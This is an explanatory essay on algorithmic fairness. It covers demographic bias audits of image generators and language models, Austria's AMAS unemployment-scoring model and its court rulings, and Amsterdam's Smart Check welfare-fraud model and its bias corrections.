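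In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited eight newer image generators, four Western and four Chinese. They asked each model 1,000 times for "a photorealistic portrait of a person". The audit covered 56,000 faces in total, including those from further requests that named an emotion. The table shows the results for the plain request.

| Generator | Women | Black people | Black women under 40 |
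|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| World population (estimate) | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |

Some models draw too few women and others too many, so an instruction to draw more women would reduce the skew in Proteus and increase it in SANA. Checking sex and race separately can also miss a gap. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, drew a fair number of Black people, but hardly any of them were young women. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old.

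Small changes to the request altered who appeared. Asking for a sad or fearful person produced more white, middle-aged men. Kolors drew women 46.2% of the time in English and 0.3% of the time in Chinese, though neither request specified a sex. A developer who tests a correction only in English could miss a much larger skew in another language. All eight models are publicly available to download, so the audit doesn't show how Google's or OpenAI's own generators behave. It does show that the problem Google set out to correct still exists, and skewed pictures can slightly shift what viewers believe.

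### What a diversity instruction does to historical pictures

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such a correction reduces historical accuracy. Google had switched off the feature in Gemini, so they tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion instead. They listed 756 groups of participants in historical events, then used Wikipedia and a language model to label which races or sexes had taken part. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

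The researchers asked for pictures of each group with and without an added instruction to show diverse people. The FairFace classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. A picture's accuracy is the share of these seven racial groups that it correctly included or left out. The table shows the results for DALL·E 3.

| Words added to the request | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per picture |
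|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| A reminder that people of any race can have the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "from diverse racial groups", plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| The reminder, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without the instruction, though FairFace's mistakes probably account for some of the extra groups. Huang and colleagues found that FairFace misjudged race in about 20% of generated pictures. Those mistakes affect every row, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the figures themselves. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with the reminder and to 58.6% with the other instruction.

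In the last two rows, a language model added information from Wikipedia passages about the event to the request. The pictures were then more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction. This suggests that Google faced a practical dilemma rather than an unavoidable one, because better engineering could have prevented much of the damage.

### Factual questions and open questions

Fact-or-Fair, the test by Huang and colleagues, checks whether a model answers factual questions accurately and treats groups evenly when a question has no factual answer. It uses 19 American statistics, such as employment, crime and life expectancy. The factual questions are about which sex or race has the highest or lowest figure. The open questions describe a situation, for example a security guard judging which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. A group's crime rate shouldn't decide that,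 so the model's choices are supposed to be spread evenly across the groups. Refusing to guess might be a better answer, but it would not suit an image generator, which has to draw someone.

The factuality score is the share of correct answers. The fairness score combines two measures. The first is entropy, which is 1 when a model picks all groups equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. The second compares a model's answers about the highest figure with its answers about the lowest, and is 1 when both show the same mix of groups. If E is the first measure and K the second, then

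fairness = E + K − E × K

A perfect score on either measure gives a perfect total, so a generator that drew only white men would count as completely fair. This is why Midjourney scored 99% for sex on the open questions even though its entropy was only 74%. Entropy is closer to what Google was trying to improve.

Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy limits entropy. Suppose a model answers a question with k options correctly a share a of the time. Its answers are most varied when the remaining 1 − a is spread equally over the k − 1 wrong options, so

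E ≤ −[a ln a + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / ln k

With two options, the maximum entropy is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 0.47 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that is always right.

The proof applies only when the same questions measure both values. It doesn't rule out a model that is accurate on factual questions and varied on open ones, and the language models came fairly close to this. In the table, guessing would give 50% correct for sex and 25% for race.

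| Model | Facts correct: sex | Facts correct: race | Fairness on open questions: sex | Fairness on open questions: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4% | 39.8% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 44.4% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 96.7% | 47.2% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7% | 44.4% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.1% | 52.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
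| Midjourney | 48.9% | 25.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| SDXL | 52.0% | 22.5% | 98.6% | 74.4% |
| FLUX 1.1 | 49.1% | 23.5% | 91.7% | 30.4% |

The image generators did little better than guessing on the factual questions, but a portrait of "a person representing the highest" unemployment rate is an odd way to answer a statistical question. The test also has no historical scenes, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

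When the researchers put real statistics before an open question, the statistics influenced the language models' answers. Asked who was most likely to fit the description, GPT-4o picked someone of the sex with the higher figure 66% of the time instead of 50%. A system that looks up facts for historical pictures would need to leave them out of requests where they shouldn't determine the result.

### When identical treatment is a mistake

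Chatbots make a similar mistake in text. In January 2025, Wang, Phan and colleagues asked Gemini for actors who could play the last emperor of China, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. Its first suggestion was Benedict Cumberbatch. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), their paper, argues that their field had come to treat any difference between groups as bias. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded a model for treating all groups identically.

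Treating groups identically is sometimes wrong. American law has applied the military draft only to men, and it lets a synagogue consider religion when hiring a director. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness, and they wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to measure it. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets test facts, including law and employment figures. The other four depend on disputed value judgements, such as the view that employers should try to recruit more people from groups underrepresented in well-paid jobs.

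Let A be the number of questions in the first half that a model gets right, and W the number in the second half where it wrongly distinguishes between the groups. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model with 600 right answers and 200 wrong distinctions would score 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing would score a third on both measures. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

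Wang and colleagues then tried four common debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on the value questions. They also made some factual answers wrong. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness on the value questions, but the models also began to distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike.

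Newer models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the value questions. On the recruitment questions, Luna's difference awareness fell from 77% when it answered directly to an average of 25% after a follow-up prompt to answer again. One of the three follow-ups only repeated the question, so the debiasing instructions may not explain the whole drop.

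Zhang and colleagues raised Luna's difference awareness to 90% by having the model decide whether group membership mattered before it answered. But Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it mattered in only half, and its accuracy over the whole set fell from 60% to 52%. When the researchers told Luna correctly whether group membership mattered, its accuracy rose to 86%.

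### What each rule would cost

Raghavan's statement implies that image generators should follow the facts when the request determines them and vary the people when it doesn't. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) offers a general reason for such a rule, which is that variation is an error when a question has one right answer but the goal when the output is supposed to represent people. The same request can call for both accuracy and variation. In a picture of German soldiers in 1943, historical facts largely determine the soldiers' sex and ethnicity, but their faces and ages can vary.

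To follow this rule, the generator must recognise which kind of request it has received, and Luna's results suggest this is the hard part. Dates and places may be easier to recognise than disputed questions of fairness. Looking up the facts takes extra computing for each picture, and the system will repeat any errors in its source. It may also leave out minorities who were there. Users also need a way to override the facts, since a theatre planning a play might want a Black Founding Father.

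A company could instead ask the user. Google Translate now does this with the gender-neutral Turkish pronoun, offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". That works for a choice between two words, but two sexes and FairFace's seven racial groups give 14 possibilities for a portrait, even without counting age. Few people would want to answer questions about these traits for every picture. Asking makes more sense when the request is ambiguous and a mistake would be embarrassing.

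The company could also leave the pictures unchanged and disclose the default, for example with a note that the generator draws mostly young white men. This takes almost no effort and lets users change their request. However, the note is lost when someone copies a picture into a presentation, and it doesn't make a false picture of a soldier accurate.

### Which population to match

Even an open request such as "a doctor" requires a decision about whom to draw. Raghavan wrote that Google's users "come from all over the world" and may want "a range of people", but he did not say which population the range should match.

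One possible benchmark is the world's population. No global statistics on race exist, so Wei and colleagues made their own estimate. They assigned most countries to a single racial group and used census figures for mixed ones such as the United States. By their estimate, about 11% of people are white. A generator that matched this would show a white person in about one portrait out of nine, which would look strange to an American making a leaflet for a local clinic.

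Matching the user's own country would solve that problem. About 90% of the faces drawn by Hunyuan, one of the Chinese models, were Asian, which is severely skewed compared with the world's population but much less so compared with China's. But the company would have to know where its users are, and some want pictures of other places. Small minorities would also almost disappear from the pictures.

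The third candidate is the mix of people in the profession, but matching it reproduces status quo bias, as it did for chief executives in image search. That mix also differs between countries, so using it still requires choosing a country.

Matching the makeup of a population, whichever one the company picks, does not guarantee that each user will see a variety of people. If every person drawn has a 12.6% chance of being Black, as in the American workforce, a set of four portraits will include no Black person 58% of the time. To show variety in every set, the generator would have to draw minority groups more often than they occur in the population, so the company has to choose between variety in each set and accuracy over millions of pictures.

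## Austria's scoring of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to use a model that reflected the labour market to help decide how much support each unemployed person would get. It began developing the system, called AMAS, in 2016 and started a pilot at the end of 2018. AMS advisers would have had to use it from January 2021. The model gave women lower scores than men with the same record, and the size of the deduction was public.

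### What the model predicted

Synthesis Forschung, a Vienna research company, built the model, which Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) describe in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. It uses the outcomes of earlier clients to estimate two chances for each job seeker. The short-term chance is the probability of working at least 90 days, without a subsidy, in the next seven months. The long-term chance is the probability of working at least 180 days in the next two years. People with a short-term chance above 66% go into the high group, and people with a long-term chance below 25% go into the low group. Everyone else goes into the middle group.

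The service wanted to concentrate its money on the middle group, where it expected support to make the most difference. People in the high group would mainly get help finding a job quickly, while the middle group could use the full range of services. The trade news site PPC Land reports in *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* that the low group could still get 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialist training. According to AMS information for clients, outside providers would take over the low group's intensive counselling, freeing advisers' time for the middle group.

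The model is a logistic regression, so anyone can read its weights. The published equation gives the short-term chance at the start of unemployment for people with four years of complete records. Its baseline is an Austrian man under 30 who has at most compulsory schooling, no care duties and no health impairment. He works in services, lives in a district with a good job market, has been employed for at least three-quarters of the past four years and has no earlier spell of unemployment in that time. His log odds of 0.10 convert to a 52% chance. The table shows how changing one thing about him affects that chance.

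| Change | Effect on log odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |
| Employed for less than three-quarters of the period | −0.74 | 35% |

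The model subtracts 0.14 from a woman's score for her sex and another 0.15 if she has care duties. It counts care duties only for women, so a father who looks after his children alone loses nothing for doing so.

Some other weights look odd. Earlier spells of unemployment raise the score by up to 1.98, probably because seasonal workers lose their jobs every year and then get them back. Having taken part in a support programme lowers it by between 0.21 and 0.57. That doesn't show that the programmes did harm, because the service may have offered them to people who already had worse prospects, much as doctors gave intensive care to pneumonia patients with asthma.

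### Two applicants who differ only in sex

If a man and a woman both fit the starting description, except that each has been briefly unemployed once before, the earlier spell adds 0.65.

- Man: 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)) = 68%
- Woman: 0.10 + 0.65 − 0.14 = 0.61, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.61)) = 65%

The man's chance is above 66%, so he goes into the high group. The woman almost certainly goes into the middle group, since her long-term chance is unlikely to be below 25%. If both had care duties, his chance would still be 68% and hers would be 61%.

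The deduction explains only part of the difference between men and women as groups. Holl and colleagues report that, among people with complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women were in the high group when they became unemployed. A three-point gap between otherwise identical people probably can't produce a difference that large, so most of it must come from other characteristics that differ between the sexes, such as occupation and work history. Deleting the line for sex would therefore leave much of the difference in place. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem with word embeddings.

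### The service's defence

Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, defended the model in 2018. He argued that the service used the deduction to reflect the disadvantage women face in the labour market, not to endorse it, and that leaving it out would make the estimates wrong without stopping employers from discriminating. An adviser who saw a woman scored as if she were a man would think she needed less help than she did.

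The service also argued that women could gain from the deduction, because it moves some of them from the high group to the middle group, which was to get the most support. In the example, the woman at 65% can get intensive support, while the service expects the man at 68% to find work largely by himself. The hypothetical lender's model had the opposite effect, because a worse estimate meant a refusal.

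But the argument works only at the upper threshold. The paper doesn't give the equation for the long-term chance. If it contains the same deduction, a man with a 26% chance would be in the middle group, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 23% chance and be in the low group. She would lose access to specialist training that he could still get. The deduction for people aged 50 or over is five times as large. It would lower a long-term chance of 40% to just under 25%.

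Few people start out near the lower threshold. When they became unemployed, 3% of the men and 5% of the women with complete records were in the low group. Among those still unemployed, 45% were in it after one year and 65% after two. Among people in Vienna with fragmented work histories, 29% were in the low group from the start and almost nobody was in the high one. The defence is therefore reasonable for a woman with a steady work history who has just lost her job, but much weaker for one who has been out of work for a year.

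### The critics' case

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues (2020) studied the system's technical and policy documents and disputed that it was neutral. People had decided what counted as success, which characteristics to include and where to set the thresholds, at a time when the government was trying to save money. The data do not show that job seekers who score below 25% should get less support rather than more.

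The system can also present a problem with employers as a trait of the job seeker. If employers avoid hiring mothers, a mother's file shows a low "integration chance", which an adviser reads as a fact about her. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm* page summarises a longer German report by some of the same researchers, which found far-reaching consequences for staff as well as job seekers.

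The scores were also coarse. Everyone with the same combination of characteristics got the same score. There were 81,000 possible combinations, but education had only three levels, so a trained electrician and a trained hairdresser would count as equally qualified. The model also left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. The service expected advisers to fill these gaps, but *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* explains that it also wanted them to work faster. Advisers with less time for each client are more likely to accept the score they are given.

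Another criticism is that the system would not have achieved the service's own aims. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances than for people with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle group would therefore not have brought the expected gain in efficiency.

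The model predicts who will find work, which is different from predicting whom a course will help. Suppose a course raises one person's chance of finding work from 20% to 30% and another's from 50% to 60%. Both gain ten percentage points, but only the second person would be offered the expensive version of the course. This is the most damaging criticism, because it would apply even if every score were exactly right and nobody objected to the deduction for women.

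### Why the model can't treat the groups alike in every respect

The model did treat men and women alike in one way, because a high score meant the same for both. In the high group, 80% of both men and women found work in time. A dispute in the United States had already shown that this kind of equality involves a trade-off.

The dispute was about COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in one Florida county, 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and Alexandra Chouldechova soon proved that a model usually can't satisfy both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan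 proved a closely related result.

In terms of the Austrian model, let

- p be the base rate, the share of a group who find work in time
- V be the share of those in the high group who find work
- T be the share of those who find work whom the model had put in the high group
- F be the share of those who don't find work whom the model had put there by mistake.

In a group of N people, Np find work, and the model puts NpT of them in the high group. These are a share V of everyone in the high group, so the number of mistakes there is NpT(1 − V)/V. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who don't find work gives Chouldechova's identity:

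F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

If men and women have the same V but different p, they can't also have both the same F and the same T. The only useful exception is when the high group contains no mistakes.

In an example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, suppose 600 of the men and 500 of the women find work in time. These base rates are invented, but the sizes of the high groups and the 80% hit rate are real.

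| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Find work in time | 600 | 500 |
| In the high group | 390 | 210 |
| In the high group and find work | 312 | 168 |
| In the high group and don't find work | 78 | 42 |
| T: found work and had been in the high group | 52.0% | 33.6% |
| F: didn't find work and had been in the high group | 19.5% | 8.4% |

The identity gives 600/400 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.52 = 0.195 for the men and 500/500 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.336 = 0.084 for the women.

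For T to be 52% for women as well, the service would need 260 women in the high group who go on to find work. With a hit rate of 80%, the group would include 325 women, 65 of them by mistake. F would then be 13%, still below the men's 19.5%. To raise F to 19.5% too, the service would have to add 32 or 33 more women who won't find work. The hit rate for women would then fall to about 73%, and a high score would no longer mean the same for both sexes. The service can choose which kind of equality to give up, but better programming wouldn't let it keep all three.

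The effect of unequal error rates depends on whom each mistake harms. A defendant wrongly rated high risk might stay in jail, while a job seeker wrongly placed in the high group gets too little help. In this example, that happens to a larger share of the men who need help than of the women who need it, so the unequal error rates would support the service's claim that women could gain.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* applied the model to real data on young job seekers in Vienna and found that it would have misclassified more than 30% of them. The model also tended to put women in the high group by mistake, so they would have lost support. The study covered only one age group in one city, but it casts doubt on the supposed benefit to women.

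### Two arguments for correcting the score

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound an earlier injustice. One of her examples is an insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has beaten her. The insurer did not cause the violence and may be right that she is a higher risk, but it makes her worse off because she was wronged, which extends the harm to another part of her life. Similarly, if employers reject a woman because of her sex and the employment service then denies her a training course because employers reject her, the service adds to the employers' injustice.

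Hellman's duty concerns only what results from injustice, so to apply it the service would need to know how much of the deduction comes from injustice. The −0.14 covers every difference between the sexes that the other characteristics miss. Some of it may come from discrimination and some from how far people are willing to commute, and the equation can't separate them.

The duty might also demand too much. A hospital that rejects an applicant without a medical degree may be adding to the injustice of the bad school she went to, but it should still reject her. Hellman answers that other reasons can outweigh the duty. This resolves the hospital case, but the employment service must still decide how much weight to give the duty against its budget. The duty also doesn't count against the deduction at the upper threshold, since a woman who gets more help because employers discriminate isn't worse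 off for getting it.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always pass it. In the example, such a model would put exactly 600 men and 500 women in the high group. It would make no mistakes about either sex, so it would pass any comparison of error rates, whatever had caused the difference of 100. A bias-transforming measure, such as one that compares the shares of men and women in the high group, would show a gap of 60% to 50%, which someone would then have to account for. Wachter and colleagues argue that European anti-discrimination law aims to change such inequalities, so an organisation that relies on a bias-preserving measure should have to justify it. In the United States, whether unequal results should count as discrimination at all is disputed.

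Applying a bias-transforming measure to the score in Austria would have backfired. To equalize the shares of women and men in the high group at 39%, the service would have had to move 180 more women in every 1,000 into that group, and those women would have lost access to intensive support. The measure makes more sense for comparing who gets training, but even there, equal shares might be too low for women if they face more obstacles than men. Wachter and colleagues could reply that a gap is meant to start an inquiry rather than impose a quota, but the people conducting the inquiry would still have to decide what shares would be fair.

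### Whether the use matters more than the score

Two employment offices could use the same model and give the same woman a 23% chance of finding work. The first might put her at the top of the list for a training course because she needs it most, while the second might take her off the list because she is unlikely to find work. The model's deduction for women would then help her get the course in the first office and keep her out of it in the second, even though the score is equally accurate in both.

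This suggests that the dispute over the −0.14 focused partly on the wrong number. Whether the deduction harmed anyone depended more on the decision to give less to people below 25%, which the service could have changed without changing the model. If programmes work about as well for the low group, the service might have lost little by giving that group priority.

The score itself still matters, because if it is wrong, the first office will also send people to the wrong courses. A job seeker who learns that her chances are officially low may stop applying, even if she gets more help. After the model is built, a later manager who needs to save money can also change how the scores are used, by moving a threshold or reversing the priorities overnight. A promise to use scores only to help people is less reliable if it isn't in a law or another rule that the manager can't change alone. Correcting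 the model itself is harder to undo, and Amsterdam later tried to correct a model for checking welfare applications.

### The ban and the courts

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the authority had two main objections. First, the law described the service's tasks only in general terms and did not expressly allow profiling. Second, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority thought these were not binding enough to stop an adviser from simply adopting the score.

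The service called the score a "second opinion". In slides, the AMS (2020) told staff that advisers made the decisions, with some exceptions. A fixed rule assigned young people and anyone with a promised job to a group, and a further check could produce a different result from the adviser's.

The service appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because a person made the final decision. The authority then took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court. While it was pending, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Banks had relied on SCHUFA's scores in this way, refusing almost everyone with a poor score.

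Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment. It accepted that the law allowed the service to process the data to estimate people's chances. But it found nothing in the Employment Service Act permitting an automated decision, so the case depended on whether the score was decisive in sorting people into groups. A person's sign-off on the result was not enough to show that the score wasn't decisive. The lower court had never established how advisers used the score, so it had to re-examine that question.

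On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the service again. PPC Land reports that the court relied on what advisers were supposed to do. They had to interview each client before assessing the client's chances, and they had to depart from a score they thought was wrong. The system could not overwrite their corrections, and managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score without question. The authority cited expert reports that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that advisers would do so despite these safeguards.

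The safeguards are sensible, but most of this evidence is about rules and training. In one of the experiments Buijsman cites, recruiters made less effort when they worked with a more accurate system, although no one had told them to. Since the service never made AMAS compulsory nationwide, nobody knows how often its advisers would have disagreed with it under normal work pressure. The case was about data protection and automated decisions, so it didn't settle whether the deduction for women was fair.

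Accounts differ on what became of the system. In *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions, describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use" and notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. PPC Land writes that a voluntary pilot continued during the dispute. In *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (2022), Eppel, Huemer and colleagues still described a nationwide introduction as planned.

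The service itself says that it has abandoned AMAS. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news report on the ruling, Kopf says that the ban also covered storing the data, so the service had to delete everything it had developed in autumn 2020. It lost nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million. He said that too much time had passed, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. His account is the more reliable one, since he runs the service and had every reason to announce a revival if he had wanted one.

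In January 2024 the service launched the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that gives information about jobs and doesn't score anyone. Users soon reported that it suggested computing to a young man and gender studies to a young woman with the same profile. Unlike the AMAS equation, with its −0.14, the chatbot has no single term that developers could find or delete to remove the bias.

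## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Austria's employment service defended a score that rated women below men with the same record. Amsterdam instead tried to correct bias in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, adjusted it, tried it on live applications and then abandoned it. It also opened its files to MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, whose joint investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

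### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant in or visit unannounced. The applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

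The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first reading. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of those cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

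Amsterdam's officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm's risk profiles to look for childcare benefit fraud, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city had also once used a scorecard that counted an applicant's gender, education, neighbourhood and children as risk factors.

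### The model and its training data

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features to estimate whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and flagged any that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, lists the kinds of data Smart Check used: address and housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. One feature was the number of addresses on file for the applicant. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

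The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a curve for each feature, like the additive model for pneumonia. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city preferred it to more opaque methods. The register entry stresses that staff could see which data had led to a label, but it doesn't explain why the city didn't use a simpler model, such as a scorecard with one weight per feature. Accuracy is a likely reason, since the pneumonia model's curves had predicted slightly better than single weights.

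The training data had two weaknesses. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The model was therefore trained on a much higher share of suspicious cases than it would encounter in use. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could reproduce investigators' prejudices, just as a lending model can reproduce those of loan officers.

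### Choosing what to equalise

Nationality was not one of the model's features, so no curve showed how it treated people without Dutch nationality. To find out, the city had to compare the model's results between groups, and the answer depended on how it measured the difference. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
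| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch nationals worse by the last, because flags against them were more often wrong.

The city decided to equalise the second measure, the false positive share. An investigation without cause does harm, and officials wanted every group to bear that harm equally. They rejected the last measure because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, point out that a choice like this looks technical but can't be separated from a value judgement.

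The city's measure also understates the problem for non-Dutch applicants. By that measure, they were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. But a smaller share of them had files with nothing to investigate, so the wrong flags fell on a smaller group. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who were not Dutch were about 70% more likely to be flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch rate on its measure from 17.7% to the Dutch rate of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged about 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

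### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

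The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the model, so they turned to reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. In an invented set of 200 past investigations, half are of people with a Western nationality, and investigators found a problem in 40 of the Western files and 60 of the non-Western ones. If nationality and problems were unrelated, each group would have 50 files with a problem and 50 without. A common formula calculates each file's weight by dividing the expected number of files with the same nationality group and outcome by the actual number.

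| Nationality | Label | Actual files | Expected files | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Problem | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western | No problem | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western | Problem | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western | No problem | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

During training, a mistake on a file with a weight of 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as a mistake on a file with a weight of 0.83. In the weighted data, both groups have problems equally often, so using a stand-in for nationality, such as the number of addresses, improves the model's predictions much less. The city needs to know people's nationality only to set the weights, not to score a new applicant.

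Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions. The method treats the difference between the groups' labels as something that shouldn't be there, much as Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption does. If investigators had misjudged 20 of the 60 non-Western files in the example, the true figure would be 40 in both groups and reweighting would remove an error, but if they had judged all 60 correctly, it would train the model on a false pattern. The city had no independent record it could use to find out which was the case.

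The correction worked by the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men still got more wrong flags than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. To flag fewer blameless non-Dutch people, a model has to flag fewer non-Dutch people overall, and it will tend to drop the doubtful cases first. The remaining flags are then right more often, which widens the gap because flags against non-Dutch people were already right more often than flags against Dutch people. Groups with different base rates can't be equal on every measure at once, as the Austrian figures showed, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse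 Reports therefore goes too far in calling it mathematically guaranteed that narrowing one gap widens another.

### The live pilot

The city scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register entry, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation.

The journalists found that the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at picking out real problems. The bias had also changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

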